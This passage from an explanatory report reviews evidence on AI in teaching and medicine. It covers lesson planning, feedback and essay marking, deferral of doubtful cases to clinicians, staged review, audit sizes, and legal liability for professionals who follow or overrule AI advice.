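The trial compared teachers who had this assistant with teachers who could use any other AI. Sungu told Barshay (*Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, 2026) that the results may therefore understate the risk of relying on AI materials. They do if other AI tools are equally harmful, because students in the control group would have been harmed too. But the harm could also be specific to this assistant. Motivation fell more among students whose teachers had already used AI heavily. Those teachers would probably have used AI anyway, so either the new assistant led them to hand over more of their work, or it was worse than the tools they had been using.

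Nobody observed the lessons or analysed the materials, so the reasons for the fall are guesswork. Sungu suspects that teachers who used AI-written materials lost their personal voice, and that lessons became more uniform and a bit more boring. *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* (Pedro, 2026) reports that the researchers also suggest teachers thought less deeply about their lessons. Students' disapproval of AI is a less likely cause, since nobody told them that their teachers were using it, though some may have guessed.

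### Planning faster

Two trials in England found that AI saved teachers planning time without making their materials worse. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied science teachers who received ChatGPT and a guide to using it. The second trial tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which provides free lesson materials for English schools. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, and Aila suggests a learning objective and activities for the teacher to refine.

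| | ChatGPT, 2024 | Aila, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259, teaching science to ages 11 to 13 | 464, teaching all subjects to ages 7 to 11 |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly planning time without it | 82 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Saving | 31% | 24% |
| What the comparison group could use | No generative AI | Any AI except Aila |

The Aila trial has finished, and its results came out on 6 October 2026, according to Tes' *Oak’s AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026). The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that fewer than one in five teachers thought the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning.

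The saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used Aila. Teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Even if Aila had eliminated all planning for those lessons, the saving would have been about 7%, unless the lessons would otherwise have taken far longer than usual to plan. Some probably would have, since Aila is designed for planning from scratch. Teachers also recorded their own hours in diaries and knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the saving they expected. Still, teachers who used Aila more saved more time, which suggests that at least part of the saving is real.

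Low use also makes it harder to interpret the finding on quality. Independent reviewers judged that the Aila group's resources were no worse than the other group's, but if the sample was typical, teachers had made most of those resources without Aila. In the ChatGPT trial, a panel that didn't know which resources involved ChatGPT also saw no loss of quality, but Whittaker reports in *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* that the panel had only a limited sample to judge.

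Excellent materials don't guarantee good teaching, and these trials didn't measure what students learned. Suppose a teacher is planning a lesson on how plants feed themselves. As she writes the questions, she remembers that last year's class thought plants get their food from the soil, so she looks for an example that will expose the mistake. A ready-made worksheet might contain an equally good example, but a teacher who hasn't thought about why it is there may not notice when a student's answer reveals the misunderstanding. Kirschner argues that this preparation is a central part of teaching because it is how teachers come to understand the content and their students.

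AI therefore does less harm when a teacher reworks its output, but it then saves less time. Sungu uses AI to make games and polls for university classes, and told Barshay that improving the output takes as much time as the AI saved. A trial of guidance on using Microsoft Copilot, planned for English colleges from February to May 2027, may show more of what happens in the classroom. Researchers will observe some lessons as well as assess materials, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*.

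### Drafting feedback

Teachers have to plan in some form, but they often skip written feedback because they lack time. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI drafts would change this in a university machine learning course where comments were optional and rare. The 11 teaching assistants first marked each answer from the 88 students. For a random selection of answers, they then saw a draft comment they could use, edit or ignore.

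The drafts made the teaching assistants 10.8 percentage points more likely to write a comment. Students found the comments about as useful as those written without AI. The teaching assistants gave less feedback as the term went on, with or without drafts, but the gap between the two remained. The drafts added about ten seconds per answer, mainly because the teaching assistants were writing comments they would otherwise have skipped. Walker and colleagues, in contrast, conclude in their Stanford review that AI helps educators give more feedback without taking more time.

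Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, measured what students did with the feedback. In an introductory economics course, 354 students wrote two essays and revised each after receiving comments from one of 11 teaching assistants. Half the students received AI-assisted comments on the first essay, and the other half on the second. For each item in the marking guide, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, assessed whether the student had met the requirement and suggested a comment. If a student had discussed the market for oat milk but ignored almond milk, the software suggested asking how the two are related in consumers' choices.

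Students' revised essays were 0.50 SD better with AI suggestions, but their scores on a later test were no higher. A student can fix a paragraph on almond milk because a comment pointed to it, and still not think of related markets when answering a new question.

In both trials a person decided what the student saw. Other researchers have compared AI feedback directly with educators' feedback:

- Meyer and colleagues gave 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 comments on English essays from either GPT-4 or a teacher. The students' revisions and later writing did not differ significantly.
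- Zhao and colleagues gave 197 American college students feedback from GPT-5 or comments an educator had written in advance. The two groups learned equally well by a statistical test of equivalence, and students found the AI's feedback clearer and more motivating.

The American comparison gives the AI some advantage, because comments written in advance can't respond to a particular student's answer. The German trial found no significant difference, which doesn't establish equivalence. Lu and colleagues also cite an experiment on academic writing in which students who didn't know where comments came from rejected more than 40% of the AI's and fewer than 20% of the instructors'.

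In a trial of about 19,000 students at 178 Brazilian schools, Ferman and colleagues (2021) compared writing feedback from AI alone, feedback from AI and human graders, and no feedback. Most research on human tutors lacks this kind of comparison. Walker and colleagues report that the AI feedback improved students' essays, and that adding human graders brought no further improvement, although students thought the feedback was better. The system was older than today's LLMs, and the graders weren't the students' own teachers, whose comments might influence them more.

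### Marking essays

A wrong mark can keep a student off a course, which is more serious than the time poor feedback may waste. Researchers usually test AI marking by comparing it with trained human markers, who also disagree with each other. Shermis and Hamner (2012) compared nine scoring programs with human markers on American school essays and found that the scores were similar. *Can AI provide useful holistic essay scoring?* (Tate and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's score was within one point of a human marker's, on a six-point scale, 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the set of essays.

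Scoring within one point of a human marker is less impressive than it sounds. If human markers gave 5% of essays a 1, 15% a 2, 30% a 3, 30% a 4, 15% a 5 and 5% a 6, a program that gave every essay a 3 without reading it would be within one point 75% of the time. Researchers therefore often use a measure called quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the program that always gives a 3 scores 0.

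High average agreement can also hide unfairness to particular groups. Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays*, had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays by American students. It was harsher than human markers by about 0.9 points for most groups and 1.1 for Asian American students. Adding the same amount to every mark would correct the general harshness but leave the extra gap for Asian American students. The comparison doesn't show whether the AI was too harsh on these students or the human markers too generous. Newer models may behave differently, so each would need its own check.

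Marking programs can also reward the wrong things. Les Perelman, formerly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generated meaningless essays full of long words, and older programs gave them high scores. Lu and colleagues cite research finding that LLM feedback tends to concentrate on grammar and sentence structure, while experts more often comment on ideas and knowledge.

When grades count, a person can check the AI's mark in several ways. On the essay part of the GRE admissions test, for example, a trained marker and a program each score the essay, and a second person marks it if their scores differ by too much. The first marker judges the essay independently of the program, which protects against automation bias, and most essays don't need a second human reading. But if the marker and the program both score an essay too highly because it is long, their agreement will hide the mistake.

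A teacher marking alone could do something similar by deciding on a grade before looking at the AI's. The software used by Lu and colleagues offers a weaker safeguard by leaving the boxes for the score and final comments empty. A person has to fill them in, but a tired teaching assistant can still accept one suggestion after another. Checking only a random sample of marks takes much less work but leaves most wrong marks uncorrected.

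### Why did coaching help weaker tutors?

Tutor CoPilot, which suggested replies to tutors during online lessons, most helped students of the lowest-rated tutors, but the Turkish assistant harmed students of the lower-performing teachers. Walker and colleagues suggest that differences in the tools, the tasks and the expertise needed to use the AI's advice may explain these opposite results, but no trial has separated their effects.

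One possibility is that short suggestions are easier to judge. A tutor choosing among three replies to a child's mistake can see the mistake and how the child responds. A teacher who asks for lecture notes has far more to check and may not discover a weakness until the lesson, if at all. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones are more likely to use it unchanged. This would fit the results, but the researchers didn't analyse how teachers changed the materials.

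Tutor CoPilot's instructions also included experienced teachers' reasoning. The Turkish assistant had information about the national curriculum, but teachers still had to ask it for the right thing, which may be hardest for those who most need help. In the Aila trial, teachers who were new or less confident in their subject saved the most time. They might also lose the most by doing less of the planning themselves.

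The effect of AI may also depend on what it replaces. A weak tutor's chat reply is often generic praise, so a question suggested by AI can easily be an improvement. But a weak teacher's own lesson may still suit the class better than polished AI notes written without knowledge of the students.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem. Tutor CoPilot clearly improved students' results only on the short tests after sessions, while the harm in Turkey appeared on external exams. Coaching also doesn't always help students. In a trial with 369 American mathematics and science teachers, Demszky and colleagues found that automated feedback on their lessons led teachers to ask 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, but had no clear effect on students' reasoning. A fairer test would randomly assign similar teachers to use the same LLM either to write their materials or to comment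 on materials they had written, then compare their students' results on an unaided test.

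## How should work be divided between the professional and the AI?

Having a professional review everything an AI produces takes time and can make the results worse. A hospital or school can instead give professionals only the doubtful cases, split the job between them and the AI, or start with full review and reduce it as evidence builds up.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. Under deferral, the hospital accepts the answers that score above a threshold and gives the other cases to a clinician.

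Suppose an AI is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of them right. On the other 200 it gets 60% right. The clinician gets 80% right on any set of cases.

| | Right among the 800 | Right among the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| AI alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Deferral | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Deferral, and the clinician also reviews the 800 | 734 | 160 | 894 |

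In the last row, the clinician gains 12 cases by correcting 30% of the AI's 40 mistakes but loses 38 by overturning 5% of its 760 right answers. Because the AI's right answers outnumber its mistakes by 19 to 1, overturning even a small share of them loses more cases than the corrections gain.

The review would help if the clinician were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If she still overturned 5% of the right answers, she would have to catch more than 95% of the mistakes. If she overturned fewer than about 1.6%, catching 30% of the mistakes would be enough.

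The review can also be worthwhile if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the 12 corrected mistakes are missed cancers, and each of the 38 overturned answers sends a healthy person for an unnecessary scan. The review prevents more harm than it causes if a missed cancer is more than 3.2 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it surely is. The hospital would still have to decide whether the benefit justifies 800 extra reviews.

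To set the threshold, a hospital needs past cases with known diagnoses, so that it can measure how often the AI and the clinicians err at each level of confidence. If an error costs h and the clinician's time costs k per case, the hospital should pass a case on when

h × (AI's error rate − clinician's error rate) > k

In the 200 doubtful cases, the AI errs 40% of the time and the clinician 20%, so deferring to her is worthwhile if an error costs more than five times as much as her time on a case. In the other 800, the AI errs less often than she does, so no value of h would justify giving them to her. If some kinds of error do more harm than others, the hospital has to weight each kind separately.

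The example assumes that the clinician does as well on the AI's doubtful cases as on any others, which is optimistic because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. If she got fewer than 60% of the 200 doubtful cases right, deferring to her would be worse than using the AI alone.

### CoDoC

The best-known medical test of deferral is CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC works with existing diagnostic software without retraining it. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the software or the clinicians would do better at each possible score. The hospital chooses how much weight to give missed disease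 relative to false alarms.

The software is usually most reliable when its score is very low or very high, and clinicians take the cases in between. With few cancers in the data, many cut-offs would fit the past cases equally well, but some would do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before it chooses which range of scores to send to clinicians.

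Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, with a third opinion where needed, it reduced false alarms by 25% and radiologists' workload by 66% while finding as many cancers. In tuberculosis screening, it did better than both the clinicians and the software for three of five commercial programs. Deferral can only work if the confidence score helps to show which answers are wrong, and for the other two programs, no rule based on that score could have produced a significant improvement.

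These tests combined past decisions, so they assume that radiologists who received only the doubtful images would read them as they had during an ordinary working day.

### What clinicians do with the cases they receive

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI predicted how likely each disease was. For some clinicians, the researchers hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

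For these diseases, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions and 55% when they saw the message. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean that.

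If the clinician in the worked example also did seven percentage points worse on the cases she received, she and the AI would together get 906 cases right instead of 920, still more than the AI alone. Her accuracy might drop less if the AI handed over whole patients. In the experiment, the AI withheld one prediction about a patient while showing others, which may have drawn attention to the diseases it did mention.

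A hospital can also choose what the clinician sees along with the case, such as the AI's prediction. Sun, Strong and Noble tested this in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) on 324 chest X-rays, pooling radiologists' readings of each image into a single opinion. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. A rule that chose between the two was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. When the rule could also choose a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists handled 38% of the decisions.

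Radiologists who always saw the prediction got only 92.3%, so the gain came from showing it selectively. The rule did equally well when its only input was the disease in question. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a list of the diseases for which radiologists should see the AI's prediction. But 324 images is a small set, and 97.5% was the best result among many versions of the rule. On two larger sets of images, both kinds of deferral beat the AI and the radiologists, but the researchers simulated the effect of AI assistance.

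The best division of work may also depend on why the AI is uncertain. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs. When the medical evidence supported several treatments, the clinicians preferred the AI to summarise the options. When the AI had seen too few similar patients, they leaned towards getting no recommendation, which would also protect them from automation bias. About two-thirds would not let AI prescribe by itself without a rule for escalating low-confidence cases, but they disagreed on who should set the confidence threshold.

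### When the AI is confident because something is missing

A confidence threshold separates safer cases from riskier ones. In a telemedicine study cited in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), an AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of encounters above the threshold and 87.0% of those below it.

However, the score may not fall when the patient leaves out something important. Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a woman who reports a headache but doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Without that detail, the case looks like an ordinary headache, and the AI may confidently treat it as one. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which LLMs answered that a decision wasn't yet possible in 5.2% of cases with a complete history, and in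 only 13.8% when the researchers removed 80% of the information.

Developers can check for this weakness. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), for example, researchers withheld patients' histories, or replaced the results that confirmed a disease with normal ones, and then measured the AI's confidence again.

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose basing deferral on the evidence instead. The model judges whether the objective findings are enough for a diagnosis, without seeing its own earlier diagnosis or reasoning. The hospital accepts answers automatically only if the lower confidence limit for their accuracy is at least 95%. If one run of the model doesn't meet that standard, the system checks whether five runs agree, and if that fails too, every case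 goes to a clinician. An AI that got exactly 95% right in testing, like the one in the worked example, would fail because its true accuracy could easily be lower.

### Giving each a different job

Deferral still has the person and the AI doing the same task on different cases. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued for separating their roles more generally. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three models:

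- AI first: the AI prepares the relevant background from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- Doctor first: the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

A hospital could use different models at different times. A trauma centre might use the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when it teaches trainees.

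According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, Rajpurkar and Topol expect that separating the radiologist's work from the AI's will reduce both automation bias and its opposite, the neglect of good advice. That seems right for the doctor-first model, since the radiologist interprets the scan before the AI contributes. In the AI-first model, the radiologist still depends on the AI's summary and may read the scan differently if it leaves out an earlier cancer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when each member handled different parts of a task, which supports the general idea, but Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test it.

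### g-AMIE

Google has tested one way to divide the work in simulated consultations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an LLM-based system that interviews patients by text chat but may not give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It takes a history, asks further questions to decide between possible diagnoses, and lets the patient correct its summary. A second AI agent checks every message for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. g-AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. Later, a physician reads both alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

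In the trial, actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary-care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. g-AMIE and the clinicians all had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
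|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. But the comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their conclusions, and these physicians had no training in it.

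Independent experts in the trial also rated g-AMIE's notes before and after the reviewing physicians edited them. The edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. As in the worked example, reviewers of a fairly accurate AI did more harm than good when they changed its diagnoses.

The reviewers still helped, because they consistently removed details that g-AMIE had invented and often added urgent tests or referrals. Some of their edits may also have served purposes that the experts weren't judging, such as billing. It might work better if the physician checked the facts and the urgency of the case, and changed the diagnosis only for a stated reason. The reviewers also wanted an easier way to contact patients, which would help when g-AMIE had failed to ask something.

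*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) has since tested AMIE, the system on which g-AMIE is based, in a real clinic. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, AMIE interviewed 100 patients before their appointments. Staff had already excluded emergencies, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it. The study therefore supports using AMIE to prepare for an appointment, but can't show whether it would be safe for patients who hadn't been screened.

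### Reducing review in stages

A hospital can't know in advance how much review an AI needs. Under staged autonomy, the hospital reviews every case at first, then only a sample, and finally lets the AI act alone within fixed limits. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest starting even more cautiously, with the AI only pointing out possible problems. It may then make recommendations for a person to review and, once there is convincing evidence that it is safe, act directly on narrowly defined tasks under continued supervision.

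Some limits should apply at every stage. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, gives the example of a stable patient whose kidney function has recently worsened. An AI that renews prescriptions should refer this patient to a professional, however well it has done on other cases.

The hospital also needs conditions for restoring review, and it should set them before it has a financial interest in continuing without it. It could return all similar cases to full review after a single severe error, an error rate above an agreed limit, or a sudden rise in the share of cases that the AI handles alone, and keep them there until someone finds the cause. Mesko stresses monitoring after an update to the underlying model. A major update should probably send the AI back a stage, because the earlier results came from a different system.

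### How many cases must an audit check?

If an AI makes a dangerous error in a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. An audit that finds no dangerous errors in n randomly chosen cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n.

| Cases audited without finding an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
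|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the audit finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

A good reason not to end the initial period of full review too early is that it gathers evidence faster than checking a sample. A company that issues 1,000 prescriptions a month would check 3,000 in three months under full review, but would need 30 months if it checked only a tenth of them, the minimum in the last phase of Utah's acne programme.

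The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she catches only 30% of them, like the clinician in the worked example, the limit becomes 10/n, and 3,000 cases with no detected errors show only that the error rate is below about one in 300. Auditors should therefore judge at least some cases before they see the AI's answer. These blind checks would also show whether clinicians still do worse than the AI on the cases assigned to it.

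### Which tutoring messages need a person?

Having a person approve every AI message saves little money, so a school should reserve approval for messages that could do lasting harm. A hint about adding fractions rarely needs approval, because a student given a bad hint will probably get the next question wrong, and the platform can detect that because it has the right answer. Marks that count towards a grade and decisions to move a student to an easier course do need a person's approval. Explanations in subjects without an answer key need more checking than those in mathematics, at least until the school has audited a large sample of them.

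If a student mentions abuse or self-harm, the system should alert a person immediately. Vedadi and colleagues describe Therabot, a mental-health chatbot that can already pass a conversation to a clinician within minutes. With Mo, a medical chatbot, a doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, which would be far too slow for a student waiting for a hint. ASHABot, which advises community health workers in India, sends nurse-midwives only the questions it can't answer. The answer they agree on is then used to improve the system's stored knowledge, and teachers could do the same for questions an AI tutor can't answer.

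The AI's confidence is a poor guide to when an ordinary lesson needs a human tutor. An AI can be certain, and correct, about how to add fractions while the student has stopped paying attention. Better signals would come from the student's behavior, such as making the same mistake after two hints, repeatedly asking for the answer, or doing well with the AI but badly on an unaided test. The system should also alert someone when a student stops logging in.

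The threshold for calling a tutor can be low. At the British pay rate in Eedi's estimate, an unnecessary five-minute visit costs about £3, while a student who doesn't get help may stay confused for weeks. None of the tutoring trials described earlier compared signals for calling a tutor, so a school would have to find out for itself which signals identify the students who benefit from a visit.

Schools can use the 3/n rule too. To show that fewer than one message in 1,000 is harmful, the rule calls for checking 3,000 messages, or about 375 conversations if each has about eight AI messages, as in the LearnLM trial. A school would need to check more than that, because mistakes in one conversation often have the same cause.

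## Who answers for a mistake, and what does the law require?

Most legal experts think a clinician who uses AI advice is still responsible for the decision, even if she had little chance of catching the AI's mistake. The European Union (EU) has passed a law requiring human oversight of many medical and educational uses of AI, but those rules don't apply until December 2027 and August 2028. American rules vary by state, and Utah's decision to let AI prescribe may conflict with federal law.

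### Reasons to keep a professional that don't depend on accuracy

Even if an AI made fewer mistakes working alone, a hospital or school might want a professional involved because somebody has to answer for the mistakes that remain. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". But accountability can mean several things, some of which a company or an insurer could provide.

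People harmed by a mistake want an explanation. A company can show its software's inputs and outputs, and a hospital can explain why it chose that software, but it is harder to say why the software was wrong about a particular patient. An LLM will generate reasons if asked, but they may have little to do with how it produced its answer. Doctors sometimes invent reasons afterwards too, though a patient or a court can question them about what they saw and did.

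The threat of punishment gives people a reason to be careful. A regulator can take away a doctor's licence, and it can fine a company or make it withdraw faulty software, which protects every future patient. Punishment can therefore give a company a reason to be careful too, but only if regulators keep the power to impose it. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

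Compensation is the easiest need to meet without a professional, because a doctor's insurer usually pays it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician.

Finally, patients and students need someone with a duty to look after them. Suppose a 12-year-old tells an AI mathematics tutor that she is afraid to go home. The software can raise an alarm, but somebody has to talk to her, decide whether to call social services and check the following week that she is safe. Schools in England must give a senior member of staff responsibility for child protection. A company could employ people to do this work, but it couldn't replace them with insurance.

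Of these needs, only the duty of care clearly requires a person, and that person doesn't have to approve everything the AI produces.

### Blame without control

Keeping a professional involved so that someone is accountable can be unfair to that professional. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

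One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no instrument that showed the water level directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's designers hadn't given them the information they needed.

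In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in a second.

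Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability. In one of her examples, from the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The technician had no way of knowing about the overdoses, so plaintiffs and newspapers blamed the machine instead. A doctor who approves an AI's prescription is more exposed to blame than that technician, because the records show that she looked at the case and approved the prescription.

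Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that requiring oversight can make things worse for the public. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. An agency may then adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails.

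Utah cited physician oversight when it refused to suspend the Doctronic programme, but the reviewing physicians judged each prescription renewal from information the AI had gathered.

Green opposes leaving decisions to algorithms alone and would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A hospital could apply the same test to its own reviewers. The physicians in the g-AMIE trial would have passed when checking facts but not when changing diagnoses.

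### What would real control require?

Defenders of oversight can reply that these examples only show what happens when organisations design it badly. To control an AI's decisions, a professional needs time, information, authority and skill.

A doctor who approves 60 prescription renewals an hour has one minute for each, which is enough to read the AI's summary but not to look for what it left out. She also needs information from outside that summary, such as the patient's full record or answers from a quick call to the patient. She needs the authority to reject the AI's advice without penalty. If her hospital makes her justify every rejection but no approvals, she will learn to approve. She also needs enough skill to solve the case herself, which regular work with AI may erode.

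A hospital can measure whether its reviewers have this control by slipping test cases with known mistakes into doctors' queues and counting how many they catch. If they catch only 30% under normal working conditions, the hospital should answer for the real mistakes they miss, because it knew that its safeguard usually failed.

If the reviewer catches some dangerous mistakes, patients are better off with her, so unfair blame is also a poor reason to remove her. The law can instead move liability to the hospital or the developer.

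### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

To hold a doctor liable in negligence for a wrong diagnosis, a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused the harm. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that most legal experts treat an AI adviser as a tool that the doctor must use with appropriate care. The doctor can therefore be negligent for following advice that a careful doctor would have questioned, or for rejecting advice that a careful doctor would have taken.

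Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that English law doesn't require a doctor to follow an AI that is right more often than she is. Since the *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor has had a good defence if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The *Bolitho* case of 1997 added that this opinion must be logical, so courts can reject an outdated custom. Berz proposes that a duty to rely on AI should arise only when an institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor can understand its output well enough to judge whether it applies to her patient. The proposal covers software such as scan readers but not LLMs.

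Berz's condition seems right, because an average is a poor guide to a patient unlike those in the test data. But the condition could also protect a doctor who ignores excellent advice because nobody can explain how the software works. Doctors often use drugs that trials have shown to work, even though nobody fully understands how they work.

Good records help whichever way the doctor decides. According to Berz, courts expect an explanation when a doctor departs from clinical guidelines and can draw conclusions against a hospital or company that failed to keep information about what its AI did. English courts may soon hear cases involving AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

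### Do jurors punish doctors for overruling AI?

Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for missing something that an AI caught. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors and read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers varied what the jurors were told about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

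| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Knowing that the AI's all-clears are sometimes wrong probably made the bleed seem harder to spot.

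Real jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements between radiologists and AI. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 20 show a bleed. A radiologist who correctly rejects the 80 false alarms saves those patients from unnecessary tests, and nobody sues her. If she also rejects one true alarm, the jury hears about that case. Telling jurors how often the AI raises false alarms would give them a fairer picture.

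In a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*), nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. Hospitals could therefore reduce their legal risk by requiring a second reading, even if it takes up radiologists' time without improving care. A second reading might not help the defence if the AI had missed the bleed too (AJMC, 2026).

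These experiments are simpler than a trial, where jurors hear from experts and discuss the case. In Germany, court-appointed medical experts have more influence than laypeople. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues therefore asked German physicians, as well as the German and American public, about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected that advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

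| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group judged a dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, although some of these differences could be due to chance. The American public rated a dose 0.42 points higher if it matched the AI's recommendation, compared with 0.29 points higher if it was the standard dose. The researchers excluded more than 40% of the lay participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, so the results may not represent the whole public. But an earlier American experiment found the same pattern (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*).

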